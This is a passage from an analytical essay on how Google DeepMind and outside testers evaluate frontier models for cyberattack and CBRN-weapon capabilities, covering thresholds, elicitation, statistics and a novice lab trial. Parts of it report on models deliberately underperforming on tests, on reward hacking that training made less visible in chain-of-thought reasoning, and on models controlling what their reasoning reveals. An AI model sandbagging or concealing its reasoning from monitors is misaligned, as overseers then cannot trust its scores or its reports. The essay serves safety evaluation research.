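There can be good reasons to raise an alert level. In the example, closer study might show that the test is easier than the real task and that the CCL corresponds to a score of 90. The alert level should then rise to 70. As with rewritten CCL definitions, outsiders can tell a good reason from a convenient one only if the company explains the change.

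Google uses early warning evaluations for both CCLs and TCLs, but sets alert thresholds only for CCLs. A model could therefore reach a TCL without a formal alert beforehand.

### The fixed intervals of version 1.0

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements such as better algorithms. For example, tripling the computing power and doubling the efficiency of the methods gives a sixfold increase. Each set of tests had a "pass" condition, and a model that met it might reach a CCL before the next round.

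Testing at regular intervals makes a buffer easier to calculate because testers know roughly how much progress to allow for. Under version 3.1, the next full assessment comes when Google releases a new frontier model or decides that an update has changed the model enough. Staff therefore have to predict both when that will be and how fast the model will improve.

The old schedule was also based on training progress instead of release dates, so it could have required tests on a model that only Google's staff were using. Google still assesses saved versions of a model during development "as appropriate", but version 3.1 sets no interval.

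A fixed schedule can waste effort testing a model that has barely changed. It can also miss a sudden improvement that takes little computing power, such as one from better tools. Google's current approach handles both cases better if its checks for change work well. Combining a schedule with those checks would be safer than using either alone.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out its full ability. Testers can write better prompts, give the model more computing time per answer, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a long task in steps. Google says it seeks to use such additions so that it also tests the systems people will probably build with the model. In 2024, it listed better elicitation as future work, to avoid underestimating what its models can do.

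The number of attempts a model gets can greatly affect the test result. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. An attacker who can easily tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying, so a test that allows one attempt would badly understate the danger.

Ordinary product benchmarks often use different rules from danger tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* compares models without additional tool calls to keep the comparison fair. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it counts a single attempt by Deep Think, while the outside leaderboard's figures for other models use the best of 32. These choices are fine for comparing products if the developer discloses them, but a danger test has to account for attackers, who have no reason to give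 up tools or stop after one attempt.

Refusals cause a similar problem. A model that can explain how to carry out an attack but refuses to do so will score badly on a simple question-and-answer test. The score then measures the safeguard, which an attacker may be able to get around. To measure the ability, testers need a version of the model that does not refuse, or another way to get past the refusals.

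Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose the model in the buffer example scores 55 without tools but would score 70 with good ones. It should have triggered the alert at 60, and the 8-point margin is too small to cover the 15 points the testers missed.

Google accepts that others may work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than it does when assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no small team can draw out everything the internet will after release, so developers should account for this when setting their thresholds. Doing so means using a larger margin for error in the formula.

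A model can also become more dangerous after its release, without any change to its weights, as people find better ways to use it. Google's rule for repeating a full assessment applies to new versions, so it would not by itself require a new assessment in this case. Google partly makes up for this by monitoring released models and can also run its early warning evaluations more often.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation in its overview of the assessment, and further sections on elicitation for cyberattacks and manipulation.

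### When Google "cannot rule out" a threshold

Tests may not give a clear answer near a CCL. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind says it applies a safety margin for uncertainty, including the limits of its threat models and tests. If it cannot rule out from the evidence that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. In the invented example, this would happen at scores of 72 and above, where the 8-point margin reaches the CCL.

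Google needs good evidence that a model is below the CCL to release it without extra safeguards, so uncertainty leads to more protection. If Google restricted a model only after showing that it was dangerous, uncertainty would favour release without those safeguards.

The rule should discourage weak testing, because poor tests leave more uncertainty, which strengthens the case for safeguards. But this works only if testers recognise how weak their tests are. A team that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities will get low scores and may take them as good evidence of safety.

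A model can receive this verdict without having reached the CCL, and Google can reverse the verdict, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Gemini 4 Argon received it because Google had too little evidence to place the model safely below the biological and cyber CCLs.

Google does not say how confident it must be to rule out that a model has reached a CCL. A team that requires 99% confidence will conclude "cannot rule out" much more often than one that requires 80%. If Google stated its standard, readers could tell whether a new verdict reflected a more capable model or more cautious assessors.

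### What the tests can miss

The tests are proxies, meaning they measure something easier and safer to test than the harm itself. Google DeepMind says its multiple-choice questions on dangerous science cover information that an attacker would need, but that would not be enough to cause harm. A high score therefore does not show that a model could help someone carry out an attack. Google also calls model evaluations "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially for work that depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and struggle to write down.

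The model tested may also differ slightly from the one released to the public. Google ran its full set of CBRN evaluations for Gemini 3 Pro on a similar earlier version, and outside groups also tested an earlier version. Google then checked the final version's general capabilities and found no material change. As a precaution, it also ran limited CBRN tests on the final version, and the results did not convince it that a full re-evaluation was necessary.

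Testing an earlier version is understandable, because thorough tests take time and developers often keep improving a model until shortly before release. But even a first release can then depend on the lighter checks, which detect broad improvements better than narrow ones. Targeted tests on the final version, such as those Google ran for CBRN, are therefore worth the extra effort.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This creates a harder problem if the model then deliberately underperforms, for example because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions or further training. More tools and computing time would not fix this, because the model would be holding back an ability it already has. Recognition alone does not necessarily spoil a capability test, since the model may treat the task as a puzzle and do its best.

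Low scores are harder to trust than high ones because a model can easily fail on purpose at a task it could solve. It cannot solve a difficult new task by pretending to be capable, although it may cheat or have seen the answer in training. Testers can look for suspicious gaps, such as when a model programs very well but fails simple hacking tasks that require the same skills. They can also read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that it is holding back.

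Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its CBRN assessment, but no separate section on the subject for cyberattacks or manipulation. A model could have a motive to hide an ability in any of these areas, so there is a good case for examining this in all three.

Another experiment in the Argon report suggests that a model's written reasoning may be an unreliable check. Google studied how training that puts pressure on this reasoning affects reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a collection of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable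 run without that pressure, the share stayed roughly the same.

This was a small run that did not feed into any released model, and it concerned cheating on tasks rather than deliberately failing tests for dangerous capabilities. It still shows that training can make a model's reasoning less revealing while the bad behaviour continues. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. If a model can control its reasoning this well, testers should give little weight to finding no stated plan to underperform.

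## Testing for cyberattack capability

Hacking is easier to test safely than most dangerous abilities, because a model can attack a practice network and a computer can check whether the attack succeeded. Google's main test, the "key skills" benchmark, grew out of the study of attack costs by Rodriguez and colleagues. It covers reconnaissance, tool development, tool use, and operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack).

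### What a challenge asks for

Each challenge is a capture-the-flag exercise. The testers build a practice system and hide a piece of text, the flag, where an intruder should be able to reach it only by completing the task. They give the model a goal, a description of the system and instructions for its tools. The model then runs commands, reads the results and adjusts its plan until it finds the flag or runs out of turns. An attempt counts as a success only if the model finds the flag, so nobody has to judge its quality.

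The original benchmark has 50 challenges from a security firm called Pattern Labs. The firm keeps them private, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Two challenges are trivial, eight are easy, 28 are medium and 12 are hard. A hard challenge requires several insights and a lot of building work, and would be difficult even for an experienced practitioner.

Most of these challenges test a single bottleneck, such as exploiting one known flaw. Google expected them to become too easy for its models, so it worked with the same firm on a second, more realistic set. In the new challenges, the model has to carry out a whole attack in which each stage depends on the one before. Google DeepMind calls the two sets v1 and v2 in its Gemini 3 Pro report.

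A challenge counts as solved if the model finds the flag in at least one of its attempts. Google allowed 10 to 30 attempts at each challenge for Gemini 2.0 models, 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. It gave the newer models more attempts in order to detect rare successes, so some of the improvement between generations could come from the extra attempts.

### From solved challenges to attackers' costs

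Google wants the results to show how much a model would reduce the average cost of a high-impact attack. Rodriguez and colleagues propose four measures: how quickly the model completes a task compared with people using ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets. They would combine these into a "cost differential score" for each model.

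The success rate matters because an attacker pays for failed attempts too:

*expected cost of one success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds*

Suppose a model's attempt at a task costs $20 in computing and succeeds 5% of the time, so that one success costs $400 on average. If a specialist would need 16 hours for the same task, the labour would cost about $4,000 at the $500,000 a year that Rodriguez and colleagues assume, spread over 2,000 working hours. The model would therefore cut the cost of the task by 90%. A success would cost $1,500 on average if the model succeeded once in 75 attempts, and $20 if it never failed.

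Google's scoring rule gives all three models the same credit because each solves the challenge at least once. The number of solved challenges is therefore a poor guide to cost unless it is reported with the success rates. The formula also omits the risk that a failed attack on a real company will alert its security staff, a risk that practice systems rarely include.

Cybersecurity experts review the results and decide whether the model has reached the CCL, rather than calculating the verdict from the scores. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives the score and the verdict, but it doesn't estimate the cost reduction or state how many solved challenges correspond to the alert threshold or the CCL. Readers therefore cannot check how the experts got from the score to the verdict.

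### The results from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 4 Carbon

The table lists Google's main results. The last column of figures comes from different tests than the column before it, so the numbers do not form a single trend.

| Model | Hard v1 challenges | End-to-end tests | Google's conclusion on the cyber CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 of 12 | None reported | No breakthrough capability for attackers |
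| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 of 12 | None reported | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 (v2) | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No count given | No count given | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No count given | 12 of 12 simulated scenarios | Cannot rule out the CCL |

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 original challenges, including one hard one. It had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn. It often got command syntax wrong, used generic strategies, or kept trying small variations of a failed idea. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at this level mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

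Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it too. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Google also used three older sets of hacking exercises at that time, ranging from undergraduate to professional level. Google has since retired them because they add little to what the key skills benchmark shows.

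Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the hard v1 challenges, nearly all of them. In two of the 11, it found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. This was sensible, since an attacker would also take a shortcut.

Gemini 3 Pro also had advantages over its predecessors in the test, including a web search tool and more steps per attempt, so the rise from six to 11 does not measure the model's improvement alone. Google says it would rather measure its newest models accurately than keep the results strictly comparable. That is the right priority for a test of dangerous capabilities, but it makes progress harder to forecast, and the safety buffer depends on that forecast.

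Because v1 was almost solved, the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro depended heavily on v2. The model could not complete any of v2's 13 new challenges from start to finish. Google described these results as preliminary and took them as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro further in this domain because its predecessor had already reached the alert threshold. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports that the model had stronger cyber skills than Gemini 3 Pro but still did not provide the uplift that the CCL requires. Google also tested the model with Deep Think, a mode that spends more computing on each answer. After accounting for the cost of that computing, Google found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even with a lot of computing, the mode showed no sign of greater ability. In the formula above,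 Deep Think raised the cost of each attempt without raising the chance of success enough to offset that cost.

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google launched at the end of September 2026, reportedly solved all 12 of its simulated end-to-end attack scenarios, while the previous generation solved five. Those two scores are comparable with each other, but not with the earlier result of 0 of 13. Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL.

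According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026), Google said that Argon had also found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. The discovery shows that Argon can find flaws in real software as well as in exercises built to contain them, but it does not show how reliably Argon can do so. Google first released Argon to vetted defenders through its Fairwind Program.

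Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later and presented it as a model for finding flaws, proving that attackers could exploit them, and fixing them. It scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a software security benchmark, according to The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026). Google measured the public scores without guardrails. At first it limited access to trusted defenders, but Google DeepMind has since announced that Carbon is "now available".

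The Carbon score is weak evidence of whether the model has reached the CCL. Much of the work it measures is useful to defenders, and a percentage on a product benchmark doesn't show whether the model could carry out a multi-stage attack. Google also measured the score without guardrails, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary user could get from the model.

### How much 0 of 13 can rule out

Thirteen challenges are very few. Suppose they were a random sample from a large collection of similar tasks, and the model could solve a share *p* of that collection. The chance of its failing all 13 would be (1 − *p*)¹³. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual level of confidence:

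*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

A model that could solve about a fifth of such tasks would therefore still score zero one time in 20. To bring the bound below 5%, Google would need 59 challenges and no successes. The same method gives lower bounds for high scores:

| Result | True success rate compatible with it (95% one-sided bound) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 13 | At most 21% |
| 11 of 12 | At least 66% |
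| 12 of 12 | At least 78% |

Small samples are better at detecting a large difference between two models on the same tasks. Argon solved seven scenarios that the previous generation did not, and it failed none that the previous generation solved. If the two models were equally capable and had equal numbers of attempts, the chance that all seven differences would favour Argon would be 1 in 2⁷, or under 1%, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement.

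The bounds are only illustrations, because Google's challenges are not a random sample. Designers built them to cover particular skills and types of attack, and made v2 harder than v1. They had no list of all possible cyberattacks to sample from. Challenges from one firm may also resemble each other, so a model could fail many of them because it lacks one skill. The 13 failures would then provide less information than 13 independent ones, and a single improvement could turn many of them into successes.

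Scores on end-to-end attacks can also rise suddenly because the model must succeed at every stage. If an attack has five stages and the model gets through each with a probability of 50%, it completes the whole attack 3% of the time. If it improves to 90% per stage, it completes the attack 59% of the time. Its success rate per stage has less than doubled, but its final score has grown about nineteenfold. The gradual progress that Google's safety buffer relies on can therefore look like a leap in this test, and a model that scores zero may be closer to completing attacks than it appears.

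A model that scores zero can still give a human attacker substantial help. The cyber CCL concerns uplift, and Google expects partial automation to reduce attackers' costs. The invented model in the earlier cost example halves the cost of an attack without fully automating any phase, so it could easily score 0 of 13 on a test that requires the whole attack. The v2 result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out an entire attack alone in these environments, but weaker evidence about how much a criminal could save by doing the difficult parts and leaving the rest to the model. Success rates for each stage would address that question directly.

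Finally, a model could score zero on purpose. Google ran automated checks for deliberate underperformance in every domain and found none, but it manually checked transcripts for it only in the AI research and misalignment tests.

### What outside testers have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks much larger than a typical capture-the-flag exercise. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. Human professionals need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

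AISI also counts how many steps each attempt completes. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus would look harmless on a test that counted only finished attacks, although it could get halfway through this attack. Google could report its v2 results the same way.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts. With only 10 attempts per version, this doubling could be luck. The newer version also succeeded in three of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. That result is more informative because no earlier model had succeeded on it.

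AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

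The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168, which would pay for about 40 minutes of an expert's time at the labour rate in Google's cost study. Rodriguez and colleagues want tests to produce this kind of figure. It suggests that, for networks like this one, the price of expertise may no longer be much of an obstacle.

However, AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled and no defenders responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A company with alert security staff would be harder to attack, and public users would face the models' safeguards. AISI still considers the result to support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity.

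OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Argon both scored 12 out of 12, but the scores measure different things, and neither shows which model is more dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into one network 12 times, which shows reliability. Argon solved 12 scenarios, which shows a wider range, but it may have needed many attempts at some of them if Google kept the scoring rule it used for Gemini 3 Pro.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on individual challenges in attacking simulated networks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model was weaker at evading detection, where it averaged 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

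A range without active defenders tests evasion least of all skills. An attacker that can break in but gets caught half the time still causes serious trouble for organisations that don't monitor their systems, while well-defended ones have a chance to respond. Rodriguez and colleagues found a different pattern in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which succeeded in 40% of operational security challenges but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but the contrast is a good reason to report results by skill, as both did. A single total would not show whether a new model had overcome the weakness that still protects some targets.

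### Google sets and marks its own exam

Google chooses the skills to test, commissions the challenges, decides how much effort to put into elicitation, sets the alert threshold and judges the result. It also has a commercial interest in the result, since a model at the CCL needs stronger safeguards and may take longer to reach customers. Some of the same people work on both the tests and the public reporting. Raluca Ada Popa helped to design the evaluation framework and, 19 months later, co-wrote Google's public account of Argon's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). This overlap is normal in a specialised field, and the people who know a test best should help to explain it, but it doesn't provide an independent assessment.

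Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the hard challenges in Google's first set, and a harder test, made up of complete attacks, then supported the conclusion that the model was below the CCL. Testing complete attacks was the natural next step, because the first set measured separate skills and the CCL concerns high-impact attacks. Google had also started work on the new test before the old one became too easy. A critic could still say that Google changed the standard once a model had nearly met it, and Google's answer would be stronger if it had stated beforehand what score on the new test would place a model at the CCL.

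The verdict on Argon counts in Google's favour. Google accepted that it could no longer rule out the CCL, when it could have tried to avoid that result by introducing a third, still harder test or by arguing that 12 simulations prove little about real harm. The evidence also supports Google's conclusion, because a test that a model solves completely cannot show the upper limit of the model's ability.

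Outside testers provide a partial check on Google's own tests. For Gemini 3 Pro, they used their own methods and concentrated on realistic situations where a model might help an attacker. They found that the model worked faster than people on some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but still struggled with hard ones. Google's cybersecurity team analysed these findings and judged them consistent with its own. The report does not name the testers or give their scores, so readers have to rely on Google's summary of the results.

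Independent groups also tested Argon, and Google DeepMind's Argon report covers their cyber work in a separate section. Such testing is more reassuring if the testers had a version without safeguards, had ample time with it, and could publish their findings without Google's approval. Testing across the wider field is also less independent because Irregular both supplied Google's benchmark and evaluates OpenAI's models. A blind spot in its approach could affect both companies' tests.

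The Zero Energy range avoids several of these difficulties. A government body designed it, ran it and published the results itself, including those of an OpenAI model that failed as well as the two that succeeded. AISI says it expects to test models from other laboratories in future. If it tested Argon, readers could compare Google's verdict with the result of a test that Google had neither designed nor graded.

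## Testing for help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Google tests for help with CBRN weapons indirectly, because testers cannot have a model help build a real weapon the way they can have it attack a practice network. Google's staff give the model multiple-choice questions, experts mark its answers to open questions, and other experts play an attacker working through a plot stage by stage. Google has also used an outside trial in which novices did laboratory work with harmless materials. The trial came closest to what an attacker would have to do, but it took months. Experts judge from all the results whether they can rule out added expected harm on a severe scale.

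### Multiple-choice questions

Google uses benchmarks written by outside groups. LAB-Bench, by the research organisation FutureHouse, tests skills used in biology research. Google reports results for three parts, which cover laboratory protocols, planning DNA cloning and reading genetic sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has questions about fixing complex virology experiments that have gone wrong.

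A computer can mark the answers, so staff can repeat these tests on many versions of a model. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind asked each question several times and shuffled the answer options, in case the model favoured a particular position. Lucky guesses still raise the score. If each question has *m* options and the model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of answers it knows, *k*, follows from its score, *s*:

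*k* = (*s* − 1/*m*) ÷ (1 − 1/*m*)

A score of 40% on questions with four options would mean that the model knew only 20% of the answers.

The questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones, and the tests become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reviewed eight developers' tests and found that public benchmarks were the most common kind. On most of these benchmarks, models had quickly approached perfect scores and clearly outscored human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test was an exception at the time.

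Developers also leave out details that readers need to interpret a score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports that used versions of the virology test. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals, which show how much of a difference could be due to chance. Unlike the other two, however, it omitted the scores of human experts, so readers could not tell from it whether the model had outscored them.

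### Open questions and staged attacks

Open-ended questions can reveal when a scientifically correct answer is useless to an attacker because it leaves out a necessary detail. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google's questions ranged from ones a layperson might ask to ones that mostly only someone with a PhD and years of experience could ask or answer. Specialists looked at how accurate and complete the answers were, and whether someone could act on them. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google also used fixed series of follow-up questions.

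In the staged exercises, which Google calls red teaming, experts look for dangerous help from the model instead of trying to break its safeguards. They divide a scenario into stages and briefly summarize what someone could learn about each stage from the internet alone. They then question the model, trying to get answers that would help a particular kind of attacker more than the web would. This comes closer to measuring uplift than a benchmark score does, because the experts can follow up on promising answers and count only what the model adds.

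The result depends on the quality of the web summary. An expert writing it may include material that a novice would never have found or recognised as important. The model would then seem to add little, even though it would have saved the novice a search that might have failed. Google could check this by giving novices the same scenario and recording what they find online.

### The two verdicts on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

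Deep Think, which Google released in August 2025, was the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold for CBRN uplift. Google tested it in full because its abilities differed so much from those of earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models. It scored higher than the best previous model on every multiple-choice benchmark that Google reported. It often answered the same open questions in more detail than earlier models, and sometimes more accurately.

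In the model card, Google DeepMind said that Deep Think gave uplift "in some stages of some harm journeys". The experts also found gaps in its knowledge. Google concluded it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL. It released Deep Think with extra safeguards, which it supported with an internal safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough). It kept the details of its threat models secret to avoid helping attackers. It also pointed out that real attacks are prone to failure and require restricted materials, special tools and practical skill.

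In November 2025, Google reported that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think did not meet the CCL. Its public explanation is a single sentence, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google ran new tests or reinterpreted the old ones. Google could have described the type of new evidence without revealing anything dangerous. It still acted in a sensible order, because the version available to users had protections while the question was open.

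Anthropic had made a similar decision earlier in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific or technical training develop such weapons. Both companies took these precautions because their models did too well on the tests for the results to be clearly reassuring.

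### Gemini 3 Pro and the value of saved time

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and found that it had reached neither the critical capability level (CCL) nor the alert threshold. Google had recalibrated both the alert threshold and the definition of the CCL. Although the rating was lower than before, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, with a notable gain over Deep Think in planning DNA cloning, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test did not change significantly.

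The verdict depended more on the experts' judgement. They found the model's open-ended answers generally accurate, but the answers contained little that was not already on the web and lacked the detail that an attacker with low to medium resources would need. In the staged exercises, the model helped with biological, chemical and radiological scenarios mostly by summarising public information, which saved time. Its answers on nuclear weapons were generally accurate and specific enough to act on, but they also added little to what was on the web.

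Outside testers reached similar conclusions. One exercise on chemical and biological weapons found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users, but that it was of minimal use to people with less training and sometimes made things worse. Testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for malicious misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest level on a four-point scale, and judged its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift. As with the cyber tests, Google does not name the testers.

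Google's cyber threat model measures danger mainly by the labour saved, but for CBRN weapons Google judged that saving time was not enough to add severe expected harm. The difference makes sense if materials and practical skill are the main obstacles, since faster reading would not remove them. But a trained person with a modest budget could be one of the "low to medium resourced actors" in Google's definition, and the outside testers expected trained users to be the ones who would benefit.

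### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Google also considered early results from a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance so that they can attribute differences in outcomes to the treatment. Panoplia Laboratories, since renamed Active Site, ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and co-funded it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) gives the full results.

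The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and had 39 four-hour sessions.

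Participants worked on five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no written protocol, technical training or human help. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

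The AI group could use Google's Gemini 2.5 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. The trial added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. All the models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute without that protection.

On the study's main measure, four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five in the internet group.

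| Result or prediction | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

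The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. This difference just missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among the 128 who attended regularly. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

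Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

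### How much the trial could detect

The trial had too few successes to reliably detect even a large effect on the core tasks. Doubling the internet group's odds of success would have raised its 6.6% completion rate to about 12.3%. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The number of people a trial needs depends on how often they succeed. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference, a standard approximation for this type of test gives:

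*people per group* ≈ 8.56 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The researchers assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when planning the trial, which gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 they aimed for. A trial would need about 350 people per group to detect an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. The null result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect the researchers assumed, but weak evidence against a doubling from 6.6%.

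The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, restrictions that a real attacker might not face.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models under test, had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and the researchers consulted it on parts of the design. However, funders had no authority over the design or how the researchers carried it out. The researchers registered their main question before starting and kept assessors from knowing which group each participant was in, which made it hard for anyone to steer the outcome.

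### Tacit knowledge or bad advice?

One explanation for the null result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, or practical know-how. A written answer may not teach someone how to recognise unhealthy cells or keep a sample free of contamination. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show what to do.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same month, found much larger effects on computer-based work. On eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The contrast with the laboratory trial fits the idea that AI models help people answer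 questions much more than they help them do experiments.

The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. A novice may not know what to ask, may leave out necessary context or may miss a mistake. Hong and colleagues also saw signs of this problem in their trial, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

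But part of the trial's failure had nothing to do with manual skill. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND studied what participants asked the models and what they did next. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focuses on the DNA task, which began with a planning problem that people could solve entirely on a computer.

In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have requested the right materials, but only 12 produced the right DNA, which suggested a 21% success rate for the hands-on work. The laboratory notebooks showed that many of them had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people had both the right components and a suitable method. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the hands-on work was 41%.

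The new rate may be too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so a lack of practical skill remained a serious obstacle. Even so, bad advice from the models clearly explains some of the failures that people might otherwise put down to inexperience.

The researchers had expected the cell-growing task to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices completed it with only the internet. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and they warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience for protection. The trial supports their warning for one basic skill, but very few novices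 completed the core tasks within eight weeks, which shows that the barrier still stopped most of them.

### When the model does the laboratory thinking

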